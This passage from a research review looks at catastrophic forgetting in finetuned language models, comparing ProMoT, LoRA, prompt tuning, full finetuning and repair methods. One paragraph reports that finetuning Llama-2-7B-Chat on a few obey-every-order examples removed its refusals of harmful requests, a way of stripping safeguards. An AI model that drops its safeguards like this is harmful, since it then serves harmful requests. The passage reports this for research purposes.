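$$P^{*}=\arg\min_{P}\mathcal{L}(\Phi_0,P),\qquad \Phi^{*}=\arg\min_{\Phi}\mathcal{L}(\Phi,P^{*})$$

The first stage is ordinary prompt tuning of the base model Φ₀, using a soft prompt P of 100 vectors. The second stage freezes the learned prompt P*, puts it in front of every input, and trains the model's weights. The user keeps the prompt for the finetuned task and removes it for other tasks.

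With English→French data, the soft prompt should learn to make the model translate into French. When the second stage begins, the prompt already makes the model write French, so the loss does little to push the weights toward producing French by default. Updates to the weights can instead improve the translation.

The researchers finetuned mT5 on English-to-French translation with both methods. The table gives BLEU scores for translation and the percentage of exact matches for trivia questions. Every test except the one on the trained task used four examples in the prompt.

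| Test | Before finetuning | Standard finetuning | ProMoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| English→French (trained) | 1.98 | 41.80 | 41.30 |
| English→German | 8.83 | 0.18 | 15.55 |
| English→Romanian | 3.92 | 0.42 | 17.80 |
| Trivia questions | 19.02 | 3.15 | 15.20 |

Finetuning on the same data could therefore ruin translation into German and Romanian or greatly improve it, depending on the method. The two methods did almost equally well on English→French, so ProMoT did not preserve translation into the other languages by learning less.

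In one published example, the task was to translate into German a sentence about a prisoner who had been moved to a larger cell. The model with standard finetuning wrote an accurate French translation. It could still translate the sentence, but it used the only language it had been finetuned to produce. The ProMoT model wrote good German, though it left out that the information came from the man's lawyer.

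The two stages had to be done in order. In tests with RTE, training the soft prompt and the model at the same time left translation at 0 BLEU and trivia below 1%. A fixed prompt of random vectors did no better.

But ProMoT prevents a loss during training rather than restoring an ability that a model has already lost. Its results show that a model can learn English→French without damaging its German ability. They leave open whether the model with standard finetuning retained its German ability, because that model and the ProMoT model have different weights.

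The original mT5 was also a poor translator, so it had little ability to lose. PaLM with 8 billion weights is a better test because it could already translate fairly well. With one example in the prompt, its English→German score fell from 23.85 to 3.77 under standard finetuning and to 19.33 with ProMoT. Its English→Romanian score fell from 19.89 to 4.02 under standard finetuning and to 13.18 with ProMoT. So ProMoT prevented most of the loss in German and more than half of it in Romanian.

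Some of the remaining loss might be erasure, but the soft prompt may also have failed to absorb the whole format. Alone, it brought PaLM to only 13.62 BLEU on English→French, compared with 39.28 for mT5, so PaLM probably had more of the format left to learn in the second stage.

Summarisation is a clearer failure. With one example in the prompt, mT5's score for news summaries on Rouge-2 (which measures the word pairs shared with a reference summary) fell from 6.41 to 0.03 after standard finetuning on French, and still fell to 1.49 with ProMoT.

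### Recovery through prompts and brief retraining

*Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan, 2024) starts from the idea that a model must infer from the prompt which task the user wants. Finetuning may bias this inference towards the trained task and leave the ability to do other tasks intact. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2024 paper for the finding that a different prompt can restore lost capabilities. We would expect this if the model had only stopped using them, and some finetuned translation models recovered similarly when the instruction was in the target language.

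Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, tested recovery through brief retraining. They invented 200,000 people, each with a birthday, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and place of work. This let them control exactly which facts a model had seen. The experiment had three steps:

1. They trained a new model on statements about 100,000 of these people.
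2. They finetuned it to answer questions about the same people, until its accuracy was nearly 100%.
3. They finetuned it on questions about 20,000 new people, without repeating any of the old questions.

In the third step, accuracy on the old questions fell to about 10% within 150 updates. To find out whether the facts were gone, the researchers took copies of the model at many points in training. They finetuned each copy for one pass over half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. The first half did not contain the facts tested in the second, so a model that had lost those facts should have scored close to zero.

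The copies scored nearly 100% throughout the first 150 updates, and the copy from the end of training still scored 96%. Almost all of the loss was therefore suppression, which Zheng and colleagues call spurious forgetting. The remaining few percent could be real erasure.

Format specialisation can't easily explain this collapse, because the old and new questions had the same form. Zheng and colleagues argue that the model lost its "task alignment", its ability to apply what it knows to a particular task. They found that the first 150 updates changed the weights in nearly the same directions as the original question training had, which suggests that these updates mostly undid that training. The lowest layers seemed to matter most. Freezing them during the third step raised the final accuracy on old questions from 11% to 44%, still far below the 96% that retraining recovered.

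Their safety experiment is weaker evidence. Training Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples of an assistant that obeys every order, repeated ten times, reduced the share of harmful requests it resisted from 100% to 0%. Training it on refusals of ten harmful requests then brought the share back to about 99%. But the test contained only harmful requests, so a model that had simply learned to refuse everything would also have scored well. The test on the invented people doesn't have this problem, because each question has its own answer.

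### Forgetting that reverses without retraining

Palit and colleagues found that old facts can return while a model trains only on new ones. They also used invented people, and trained a small model on two groups of 2,000, A and B. They split the possible answers in half, using one half for people in A and the other for people in B. For example, people in A might have home towns such as Boston and Denver, while people in B might have Lyon and Turin.

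The researchers then finetuned the model on 500 new people whose answers all came from B's half. The model soon gave wrong answers about A, before it had learned the new facts. As it learned them, its accuracy on A partly recovered, although A never appeared in the data again. Accuracy then declined slowly and did not recover again. When the new people's answers came from both halves, accuracy on both old groups declined slowly, without the early collapse and recovery.

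A simplified model explains the pattern. It represents the question behind each fact a as a vector with two parts:

$$k_a=\sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_a$$

The vector μ is the same for every fact, because all the questions resemble one another, and e_a is specific to fact a. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how similar the questions are. A weight matrix W turns k_a into an internal vector h_a, from which the model picks its answer. If finetuning changes W by ΔW, then h_a changes by

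$$\Delta h_a=\sqrt{\alpha}\,\Delta W\mu+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\Delta W e_a$$

The first term moves all the old facts together, and the second moves each one separately. Suppose the model scores the answers to an old question as Boston 6, Denver 4 and Lyon 3, and Boston is correct. If the shared change adds 5 points to every answer in the new half, which includes Lyon, Lyon rises to 8 and the model gives the wrong answer. Boston still beats Denver, so removing the shared change restores the correct answer. But if changes specific to this fact also raise Denver to 7, removing the shared change leaves Denver ahead, because the model has lost the information that ranked Boston above it.

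The shared change grows quickly at first because all the new facts push the model towards the same half of the answers. It later shrinks because the model normalises its internal vectors to a fixed length, so a large shared part leaves little room for the part that identifies a particular fact. The model can't tell the new people apart without that second part, so training reverses some of the shared change, and the old facts become accessible again.

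The researchers tested this explanation by subtracting the average change from the small model's scores for the old answers. The collapse disappeared, leaving only the slow decline. That decline is the best evidence here for erasure, because it comes from many small changes that differ from fact to fact, which no single correction can reverse.

They then repeated the experiment on OLMo 2, an openly available pretrained model with a billion weights, and tracked 422 real facts it could recall before finetuning. When they finetuned it on invented people with random employers, cities and languages, its recall of the old facts collapsed, recovered and then slowly declined, as in the small model. When they finetuned it on real products and their manufacturers, its recall of the old facts never recovered on its own.

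Most of the loss in that second result was not erasure, although it looks like it. Palit and colleagues removed the largest component of the total change to each weight matrix, and this restored most of the old facts. Removing a random component of the same size had no effect. Finding the largest component requires the base model's weights, so the edit could in principle put lost information back. But it removes only one direction from each matrix, and such a simple change seems unlikely to reinsert hundreds of separate facts.

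The difference probably arises because a product's name often hints at its maker. The shared change keeps helping the model predict the new answers, so training creates no pressure to reverse it. The researchers caution that the two sets of new facts also differ in other ways, and that they tested only one pretrained model.

A single test during training can therefore overstate or understate how much the model has lost. At the lowest point of the collapse, the model seems to have lost far more than it has, and after the recovery it may look stable while it slowly loses individual facts.

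### Losing the output before the understanding

In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how long suppressed knowledge lasts. They trained small models on an artificial language in which every symbol could be written in several equivalent ways. In the main experiment, each symbol had six forms, and the finetuning data used only three of them.

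The models soon stopped writing the three missing forms. But when one appeared in the input, they still treated it as equivalent to the others and used it to predict what came next. They lost this ability only after orders of magnitude more training.

The two losses also depend differently on the learning rate η:

$$t_{\text{output}}\propto\frac{1}{\eta},\qquad t_{\text{understanding}}\propto\frac{1}{\eta^{2}}$$

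With a learning rate one tenth as large, the models take about 10 times as many steps to stop writing the missing forms, but about 100 times as many to stop understanding them. Luo and colleagues attribute the loss of understanding to random noise in the updates, which gradually moves the weights from their original values. A lower learning rate therefore leaves more time to teach the new behaviour before the old understanding decays. This fits the earlier result that Qwen3 models kept far more of their correct answers at low learning rates.

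The researchers saw a similar time gap in a model they pretrained on two languages and finetuned on one. If the same holds for translation, a model finetuned to write only German should stop writing Polish long before it stops understanding it. That would be another reason for translation from an unseen source language to degrade less than translation into an unseen target language.

### Repairing a finetuned model

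Other researchers have tried to repair models after ordinary finetuning. In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) fully finetuned Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on seven tasks each and tested them on nine other benchmarks. Scores fell by at least 3 points in 30 of the 126 combinations of model, task and benchmark, and rose by at least 3 points in 55.

Their repair needs no further training. It splits the change in each weight matrix into components, ordered by size, and keeps only the large ones:

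$$W^{*}=W_{\text{base}}+\sum_{s_i>\tau}s_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each s_i is the size of one component, and the vectors u_i and v_i give its direction. For a square matrix, the threshold τ is about 2.86 times the median s_i. Abro and Tahir reason that the large components encode the new task and the many small ones are mostly noise from training.

The repair recovered 80.9% of the lost performance on average, and the models kept 97.3% of their scores on the finetuned tasks. Because the repair returns the small components to their base values, this result can't show what the finetuned models still contained. Averaging the base and finetuned weights in suitable proportions recovered 76.3% but gave up more of the improvements on other benchmarks.

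Palit and colleagues restored old facts by removing the largest component, while Abro and Tahir restored benchmark scores by removing the small components and keeping the largest. The two repairs may address different kinds of damage. The largest component could contain the shared change that hides old knowledge, and the small ones could contain the noise that slowly erodes it. This is only a guess, because no experiment has compared the two edits on the same models and tests.

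Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HyperRepair*, left the finetuned weights alone and added a small correcting network. They finetuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA on 12 datasets and measured general ability on 15 benchmarks. The correcting network has about 10 million weights. It reads the finetuned model's internal vectors and adds a correction just before the model chooses its next token:

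$$h_{\text{repaired}}=h_{\text{finetuned}}+\lambda(x)\,h_{\text{correction}}$$

The gate λ(x) should be near 1 when the prompt x is a general question and near 0 when it belongs to the finetuned task, where the correction might do harm. A second network generates the correcting network for each newly finetuned model, using the average difference between the finetuned and base models' internal vectors on 150 general prompts.

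The main test used three finetuning datasets that the generator had not trained on. Before repair, the finetuned models' published general scores averaged about 82% of the base models' scores. The repair raised this to 93.4%, closing roughly three fifths of the gap, and the models kept 99.5% of their average score on the finetuned tasks.

Some of the individual recoveries were large. Qwen scored 39.3% on a mathematics benchmark before finetuning and 0% after LoRA finetuning on SNIPS-7, which teaches a model to classify requests to a voice assistant. Adding a tiny correcting network raised the score to 35.8%. A network that small is unlikely to contain that much mathematical ability, so the finetuned model had probably kept most of its own.

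The average is weaker evidence for suppression, because Tang and colleagues trained the repair on labelled examples for the same 15 benchmarks. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Qwen scored 51.4% before finetuning and 65.4% after it was finetuned on contract classification and then repaired. The extra 14 points can't be recovered ability, so the repair must have improved how Qwen answers such questions. Adding the same kind of network to the base model would show how much of the apparent recovery is new learning.

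MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, gave the worst result. Llama's score fell from 64.0% to 28.1% after the contract finetuning, and the repair raised it only to 28.4%. Even with a generator that had trained on this finetuned model, the score reached only 29.9%. The finetuning could have erased some knowledge. But the same model recovered from 40.1% to 49.5% on ARC-Challenge, a science test, close to its original 54.7%, so it can't have lost all its knowledge of science.

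A failed repair is weak evidence that finetuning erased an ability. Finetuning Qwen on US Supreme Court cases lowered its MMLU score from 71.8% to 25.6%. A generator that had not been trained on Qwen raised the score to only 37.9%, but one that had been trained on it raised the score to 62.8%. Someone who had tried only the first generator might have concluded that most of the knowledge was gone.

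### Which losses each explanation fits

Suppression best explains a sudden loss across many tasks, especially when the model gives the wrong kind of answer, such as "True" or "False" to a trivia question or a French translation when the user asked for German. A few hundred updates can cause such losses, which seems like too little training to erase a language. When Zheng and colleagues checked a similarly fast loss of facts, nearly all of the facts were still in the model.

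Erasure better explains a slow decline that differs from fact to fact and remains after researchers remove the shared change. Erasure should matter most when training is long and the learning rate is high. But the evidence comes mainly from small models and facts with short answers. A skill such as translation may fade differently because it depends on many words and rules at once.

For translation models finetuned on millions of sentences, both erasure and suppression are plausible. Llama 3's switch to English on unseen pairs looks like suppression, since it wrote fluently but in the wrong language. Either could explain the near-zero scores of the small M2M models after training on 54 million sentence pairs. A useful test would be to retrain such a model briefly on a small set of sentences in the lost language, then have it translate words that the set doesn't contain. If it translates those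 words correctly, it must have kept them through the finetuning.

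## Do LoRA and prompt tuning preserve more than full finetuning?

LoRA and prompt tuning often preserve more of a model's other abilities than full finetuning, partly because they learn less of the new task. When LoRA and full finetuning reach the same score on the trained task, LoRA's advantage shrinks and sometimes disappears. Full finetuning with a better learning rate can preserve more of the other abilities than LoRA does.

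### Summarising in languages missing from the finetuning data

Some of the earliest evidence for prompt tuning comes from Vu, Barua and colleagues (2022), in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Generation*. They trained mT5 to summarise English articles in English, then tested whether it could summarise articles in other languages in those same languages. They compared full finetuning with prompt tuning, usually with 100 trainable vectors, at five model sizes.

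A model with 13 billion weights scored 37.4 on Thai summaries after prompt tuning and 30.1 after full finetuning, using a version of Rouge that also works for languages written without spaces. When given Russian articles, the model wrote in Russian 84.4% of the time after prompt tuning and 57.5% after full finetuning. For the smallest model, with 300 million weights, these rates were 10.1% and 0.0%.

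On English summaries, though, prompt tuning did much worse than full finetuning. It learned less about summarising, and it did better in Thai largely because it damaged the model's ability to write Thai less.

Both models produced unwanted English, and the prompt-tuned model produced more of it the longer it trained. By the fully finetuned model's first checkpoint, after 5,000 updates, more than 60% of the characters it wrote for Russian and Thai articles were already basic Latin letters, digits and punctuation. That model later recovered slightly, a little like the collapse and partial recovery that Palit and colleagues saw with facts.

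Longer prompts helped up to a point. For Thai, going from 1 prompt vector to 10 raised the summary score by 4.8 points, even though the model wrote Thai less reliably. Going from 10 to 100 lowered both the score and the reliability. Training can store more about summarising in a longer prompt, but also more of the tendency to write in English.

Two details of the experiment make the gap between the methods hard to interpret. Before prompt tuning, the researchers trained mT5 for another 100,000 updates on continuing ordinary text in all its languages, which they did not do for the fully finetuned models. This extra training could partly explain why prompt tuning did better in Thai and Russian. For each language, they also reported results from the checkpoint that scored best on 250 validation examples in that language. This hides some of the forgetting at the end of training, especially for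 prompt tuning, which kept getting worse.

### LoRA on code and mathematics

The best-known comparison of LoRA with full finetuning is *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, by Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024). They trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on code or mathematics, using either questions with answers (about 73 million tokens for code and 103 million for mathematics) or up to 20 billion tokens of raw code or mathematical web pages. They used LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256 and tuned the learning rate separately for each method.

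They measured learning with 164 Python problems and a set of school mathematics problems, and forgetting with the average score on three multiple-choice tests of commonsense reasoning and school science. All scores below are percentages.

| Training data | Best task score, full / LoRA | General score, full / LoRA | Better trade-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code questions | 49.7 / 49.8 | 41.4 / 50.9 | LoRA |
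| Raw code | 26.3 / 22.4 | 54.5 / 61.7 | LoRA, up to its best score |
| Mathematics questions | 64.2 / 63.4 | 55.9 / 56.7 | Full finetuning |
| Mathematical web pages | 29.3 / 20.3 | 61.3 / 61.6 | Equal at low scores, then full finetuning |

The LoRA scores are for rank 256, except the general score after training on code questions, which is for rank 64. The general scores mostly come from late in training, so a row can combine results from different checkpoints.

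The last column compares the methods at equal task scores. Biderman and colleagues plotted the general score against the task score at many points in training. The method with the higher curve preserves more general ability at the same task score.

For code, LoRA gave a better tradeoff between task score and forgetting than full finetuning. On code questions, LoRA at rank 256 matched full finetuning's task score and forgot less. LoRA had no such advantage in mathematics, and on the web pages full finetuning went on to reach much higher task scores without any further forgetting. Biderman and colleagues concluded that the pattern differed by dataset, which is a more cautious claim than their title, "LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less."

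With LoRA, a higher rank helps a model learn the new task but generally makes it forget more. After four passes through the code questions, LoRA scored 35.8% at rank 16, 41.7% at rank 64 and 49.8% at rank 256.

Biderman and colleagues measured forgetting only with multiple-choice tests, which may understate forgetting for both methods. Joshi and colleagues found that most of the damage from their finetuning appeared when the model had to write something, such as code or a mathematical solution, while multiple-choice scores stayed fairly stable.

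### How the two methods change a weight matrix

LoRA's inventors hypothesised that adapting a model needs only a low-rank change, but full finetuning doesn't seem to make changes of that kind. Biderman and colleagues examined the changes it made while training on raw code, and found that capturing 90% of the variation took a rank 10 to 100 times higher than people typically use with LoRA. A good low-rank change may still be possible, but full finetuning doesn't tend to produce one.

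Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, looked for differences in the finished weights. They broke each matrix into a sum of simple parts:

$$W=\sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each part maps one input direction, v_i, to one output direction, u_i, with strength σ_i. After full finetuning, the strongest parts closely resembled those of the original matrix, but after LoRA, some of them pointed in directions unlike any in the original, which Shuttleworth and colleagues call "intruder dimensions". A part counts as an intruder if the cosine between its direction and every original direction is below a chosen threshold.

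Models with more intruders forgot more. When RoBERTa, a small model from 2019, was trained on a sentence classification task at different learning rates, the number of intruders had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the loss on pretraining text, but no significant correlation with accuracy on the new task.

To test whether intruders cause the forgetting, they weakened the strongest one in each matrix:

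$$W_{\text{edited}}=W_{\text{finetuned}}-(1-\lambda)\,\sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}$$

The intruder is unchanged at λ = 1 and removed at λ = 0. In a Llama 2 model finetuned on mathematics with rank-256 LoRA, λ = 0.3 removed a third of the forgetting and lowered accuracy on the trained task by only 0.1%. Weakening an original part of similar strength made the forgetting worse. This is good evidence that intruders cause some of the forgetting. The method resembles that of Palit and colleagues, who restored old facts by removing the largest component of the change.

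RoBERTa also gives cleaner evidence that LoRA can forget less, because LoRA matched full finetuning's accuracy on six classification tasks and still forgot less. But at high learning rates, LoRA produced many intruders and forgot more than full finetuning. Forgetting also depended on the factor α/r by which implementations multiply BA, where r is the rank and the user picks α. Setting α to 8 at every rank gave the same task accuracy as setting it to twice the rank, but much more forgetting.

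### A wider comparison in 2026

LoRA now has many variants. Huang, Peng and colleagues (May 2026) compared full finetuning with LoRA and nine other parameter-efficient methods in *PEFT-Arena*. They trained a 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 and a 3-billion-weight Llama 3.2 on 50,000 mathematics examples or 23,000 medical ones. They also gave each model a general score, which averages its results on tests of instruction following, factual questions and reasoning.

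The method that did best overall was orthogonal finetuning (OFT), which multiplies each weight matrix by a learned rotation instead of adding something to it. A rotation leaves lengths and angles as they were. Its "block size" plays a role like LoRA's rank, since larger blocks have more numbers to train. These are some of the results for Qwen2.5 after supervised finetuning:

| Method | Mathematics | General, after mathematics | Medicine | General, after medicine |
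|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 35.3 | 47.0 | 46.4 | 47.0 |
| Full finetuning | 50.6 | 34.2 | 53.6 | 34.4 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 42.5 | 39.2 | 47.9 | 36.1 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 45.4 | 38.2 | 49.5 | 35.5 |
| OFT, block size 32 | 46.9 | 44.4 | 48.6 | 42.4 |
| OFT, block size 64 | 46.2 | 36.0 | 49.5 | 39.1 |
| PiSSA, rank 8 | 44.5 | 24.8 | 26.2 | 18.1 |
| VeRA | 39.4 | 47.3 | 28.5 | 47.0 |

LoRA looks poor here. In medicine, LoRA at rank 8 kept 1.7 points more general ability than full finetuning, but it gained only 1.5 points on the medical tests, where full finetuning gained 7.2. It did worse still on Llama 3.2, where mathematics training with LoRA at rank 8 lowered the mathematics score from 27.8 to 24.1 and the general score from 53.0 to 36.6. Full finetuning scored higher on both, with 33.9 on mathematics and 39.8 on the general tests.

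PiSSA, a LoRA variant that builds its two trainable matrices from the largest components of the original weights, did far more damage than full finetuning. VeRA, which trains only small scaling vectors, preserved general ability almost perfectly, but it learned little mathematics and made the model much worse at medicine. So training few weights doesn't guarantee that a method avoids damage or learns anything useful.

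The case for OFT depends heavily on one setting. With a block size of 32, its general score fell only 2.6 points after mathematics training, but with a block size of 64 it fell 11.0 points, and its mathematics score was slightly lower. LoRA at rank 32 did about as well as OFT with the larger block size. Such a large difference from a modest change in capacity suggests that the ranking of methods could change with other training settings. Huang and colleagues matched some of the methods by number of trainable weights, but not by how much they learned.

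They also found that the finished models had often gone too far. For full finetuning and LoRA, they moved the weights part of the way back towards the base model:

$$W(\alpha)=W_{\text{base}}+\alpha\,(W_{\text{finetuned}}-W_{\text{base}})$$

Here α (unrelated to LoRA's scaling factor) runs from 0 for the base model to 1 for the finetuned one. Intermediate values often restored general ability while keeping much of what the model had learned in finetuning. For OFT, they reduced the rotation instead. Setting the scale to 0.4 in the mathematics model raised the general score from 44.4 to 47.5, slightly above the base model's, and the mathematics score from 46.9 to 48.1.

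They tried several scales, so the best result may be partly due to luck. But shrinking each layer's rotation towards the average of the first five layers, which needed no search, did nearly as well, with 46.7 and 47.2.

Interpolating between the base and finetuned weights is different from stopping training early. Checkpoints from training don't lie on the straight line between the two sets of weights, and they gave worse trade-offs than the points on that line.

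### The learning rate as a confound

Comparing LoRA with full finetuning also means comparing two learning rates. Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA's best learning rate was usually about ten times that of full finetuning. As with Zhang's experiment, choosing each rate only by its score on the new task can make the fully finetuned model forget more than necessary.

The effect can be very large. In *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* (2025, presented at ICLR 2026), Lin, Wang and colleagues fully finetuned three models on MedCalc, a set of about 10,000 medical calculations based on patient notes. They used two learning rates and measured general ability on instruction following, mathematics and programming.

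| Full finetuning | MedCalc, rate 5 × 10⁻⁶ | MedCalc, rate 10⁻⁶ | General, rate 5 × 10⁻⁶ | General, rate 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 54.6 | 49.5 | 33.4 | 62.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 57.8 | 54.8 | 54.3 | 78.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 55.1 | 55.9 | 26.6 | 67.3 |
| Average | 55.8 | 53.4 | 38.1 | 69.2 |

With the lower learning rate, the model scored 2.4 points lower on the medical task but kept 31 points more of its general ability. Lin and colleagues note that many earlier reports of severe forgetting came from training at rates of 5 × 10⁻⁶ or 2 × 10⁻⁵.

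They also derived a bound that suggests why. Suppose finetuning has to improve the model on the new data by a fixed amount Δ. Then, under some assumptions, the loss on data that the model already handled well grows by at most

$$k_1\Delta+k_2\Delta^2\lambda$$

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the size of each step and k₁ and k₂ are constants that depend on the model and the data. Reaching the same improvement in smaller steps shrinks the second term. If k₁ and k₂ were both 1 and Δ were 0.5, the bound would be 0.70 with λ = 0.8 and about 0.53 with λ = 0.1. It could never go below 0.5, however small the steps. The formula gives only a ceiling, so the real damage could be much smaller.

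A second result is that the largest safe step shrinks as the training data includes more tokens to which the base model assigns low probability. The step is proportional to 1/√s, where s is the average number of these tokens per training example, so four times as many would halve it. This fits another experiment in the same paper, in which models learned to classify shopping search results. When the training answers contained only a label, with no written reasoning, the higher learning rate did about as well as the lower one. By the same reasoning, finetuning on a language the base model predicts poorly should require especially small steps, because nearly every word would be unlikely.

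Lin and colleagues also tested LoRA, but at the same two learning rates, which were much too low for it. It averaged only 18.1 on MedCalc at the lower rate and 26.6 at the higher one. Because LoRA had hardly learned the task, those runs can't show whether LoRA or a low learning rate protects a model better.

Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) provide a better test in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*. They taught two models facts about 200 invented authors, tuning each method separately and keeping the version that scored best on the new facts. The table shows accuracy on those facts and the average change on four general benchmarks.

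| Method | Qwen3 4B, new facts | Qwen3 4B, general | Llama 3 8B, new facts | Llama 3 8B, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 53.5 | 0 | 52.8 | 0 |
| Full finetuning | 83.5 | −9.6 | 83.3 | −9.0 |
| Full finetuning, low rate | 65.8 | −1.5 | 69.5 | −1.4 |
| LoRA | 82.3 | −7.4 | 82.0 | −5.3 |
| Full finetuning, FINCH | 83.3 | +0.1 | 84.3 | −1.2 |

With LoRA, the two models learned almost as much as with full finetuning and forgot less, by 2.2 points in one model and 3.7 in the other. This advantage was modest and didn't extend to every test. On TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model chooses true answers over common misconceptions, Qwen3's score fell by 16.4 points with LoRA and 13.9 with full finetuning.

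FINCH, the researchers' own method, is full finetuning with a different learning-rate schedule. It sets the rate in proportion to 1/√L, where L is a running average of the training loss, up to a fixed maximum. The model therefore takes small steps at the start, when its loss on the new facts is highest, and larger ones later. Full finetuning with this schedule forgot much less than LoRA and learned slightly more, so changing the schedule reduced forgetting more than switching from ordinary full finetuning to LoRA did.

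The table also shows that a low learning rate alone left the models far behind on the new facts. Joshi and colleagues ran into the same problem with US bar exam questions, where their best fully finetuned Qwen2.5 gained 23.3 points but lost 9.9 points of general ability. When they allowed a loss of only 2 points, the gain fell to 7.3. In their experiments, a third pass through the data didn't fully make up for a low rate. Cho and colleagues found that sensitivity to the learning rate varied with the model and the task, and they don't offer a universal safe value.

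Prashant and colleagues also tried averaging the base and finetuned weights, which is close to what Huang and colleagues did. The averaged Qwen3 lost 15.7 points in general ability, more than with ordinary full finetuning. They selected settings only by the score on new facts, which may have favoured aggressive training before the averaging. Moving the weights back towards the base model evidently doesn't always help.

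### Fragile base models

The same learning rate may also harm some base models more than others. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of OLMo-1B, a small open model, one pretrained on 2.3 trillion tokens and the other on 3 trillion. After instruction tuning, the version with more pretraining scored over 2% worse on several standard benchmarks.

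Their explanation is that longer pretraining makes the model more sensitive to any change in its weights, including finetuning. A small change that barely affects a model early in pretraining can noticeably damage it later, even though the model has learned more by then.

If this holds for larger models, we can learn less from the older comparisons. Developers now pretrain on far more text than they did a few years ago, so learning rates that seemed harmless in earlier experiments may be too high for current models.

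### Do frozen weights preserve knowledge?

Zhang and colleagues credited frozen weights for the better retention of LoRA and prompt tuning, but a LoRA layer's output also depends on the added matrices. For an input x, the layer computes

$$(W+BA)x=Wx+BAx$$

The second term, BAx, is zero only if Ax is zero or B maps Ax to zero. Nothing in ordinary training makes this happen for inputs from other tasks. As a simplified example, suppose a single layer scores the next word directly, and Wx gives "library" 3 points and "Bibliothek" 2. If BAx adds 2 points to "Bibliothek", the model writes the German word, even though W has not changed. Prompt tuning has a similar effect because the model can draw on the trained vectors while it processes every later token.

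Freezing the weights could still help indirectly, by limiting what training can do. The results at different ranks suggest that this limit matters more than the freezing itself. Biderman and colleagues found that models trained with higher LoRA ranks forgot more, and that in mathematics, those trained at rank 256 forgot nearly as much as fully finetuned ones. Similarly, training 100 prompt vectors harmed performance in Thai more than training 10, even though the model's weights were frozen in both cases.

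The size of the added matrix matters as well as its rank. *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics* (Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard, 2024) analyses a simplified mathematical model of attention and suggests a fairly sharp transition between remembering and forgetting as the added matrix grows. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025), a practical test of the same idea, reports that models finetuned with ordinary LoRA lost a substantial amount of their earlier ability, and that penalising changes in sensitive directions reduced the loss by about 4 percentage points. The original weights, W, were frozen in both cases.

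Huang and colleagues measured how much finetuning disturbed the model's internal vectors on general prompts. They collected the vectors from the base model, X₀, and from the finetuned model, X₁, and calculated

$$d=\frac{\min_R \lVert X_1R-X_0\rVert}{\lVert X_0\rVert}$$

R can be any rotation or reflection. If finetuning has only rotated or reflected all the vectors together, d is zero, because the relations between them are intact. A larger d means finetuning has distorted those relations more.

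| Method | Distortion d | General points lost |
|---|---|---|
| OFT | 0.128 | 7.8 |
| Full finetuning | 0.164 | 17.3 |
| LoRA | 0.181 | 16.0 |
| PiSSA | 0.438 | 34.6 |

LoRA distorted the vectors slightly more than full finetuning did, and the two methods caused about the same amount of forgetting. Across 20 finetuned models, distortion and forgetting had a correlation of 0.71. The correlation doesn't show which causes which, but it fits the idea that retention depends on what happens inside the model when it runs, whether or not the stored weights have changed.

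How far the weights move may not be enough to explain forgetting. Joshi and colleagues tracked several measures of this distance during full finetuning and found no noticeable difference between the runs that forgot catastrophically and the ones that didn't. The direction of the change, and how much it affects other tasks, must matter too.

### When LoRA's advantage appears and disappears

LoRA is most likely to forget less than full finetuning when its rank is low, its learning rate and scaling factor are moderate, and the new task is far from what the model already does well. LoRA had the better trade-off on code, which was a larger shift for Llama 2 than mathematics written mostly in English. Liu and Niehues found no clear advantage for LoRA in translation, but the models they trained could already translate.

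LoRA's advantage can also reverse when a model learns several tasks in sequence. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six datasets in turn, merging the adapter's update, BA, into the main weights after each one and then starting a new adapter. LoRA and full finetuning performed equally at first, but LoRA then lost performance on earlier tasks faster at every rank, and the lowest ranks lost the most. Each task had added its own intruder dimensions. Keeping a separate adapter for each task avoids this build-up, as long as the user knows which one to load.

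There is less evidence on prompt tuning, and it is older. The clearest gains came with large models, short prompts and languages unlike English, but performance on the trained task was weaker. Huang and colleagues' 2026 comparison leaves out prompt-based methods, as do Lin's and Prashant's main comparisons. None of these studies compares prompt tuning with full finetuning at a learning rate chosen to protect the model's other abilities.

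## Does reinforcement learning preserve more than supervised finetuning?

Reinforcement learning usually causes less forgetting than supervised finetuning on answers written by another model. Much of the difference seems to come from which answers the model trains on and the learning rate, rather than from the reward. When researchers choose both carefully, supervised finetuning can preserve about as much of the model's ability on other tasks as reinforcement learning does.

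### Comparisons at equal accuracy

Shenfeld and colleagues finetuned an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 with 3 billion weights on mathematics, chemistry questions or using software tools. They also trained a 7-billion-weight robot-control model to pick up a can. For reinforcement learning on the language tasks, they used GRPO, a common method that compares the rewards of several answers to the same question. The reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the loss had no penalty for moving away from the base model.

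Supervised finetuning needs complete solutions, so the researchers took correct ones from DeepSeek-R1 for mathematics and from GPT-4o for chemistry. They measured forgetting on six benchmarks covering commonsense, general knowledge, instruction following and programming. They tested the robot on opening and closing drawers.

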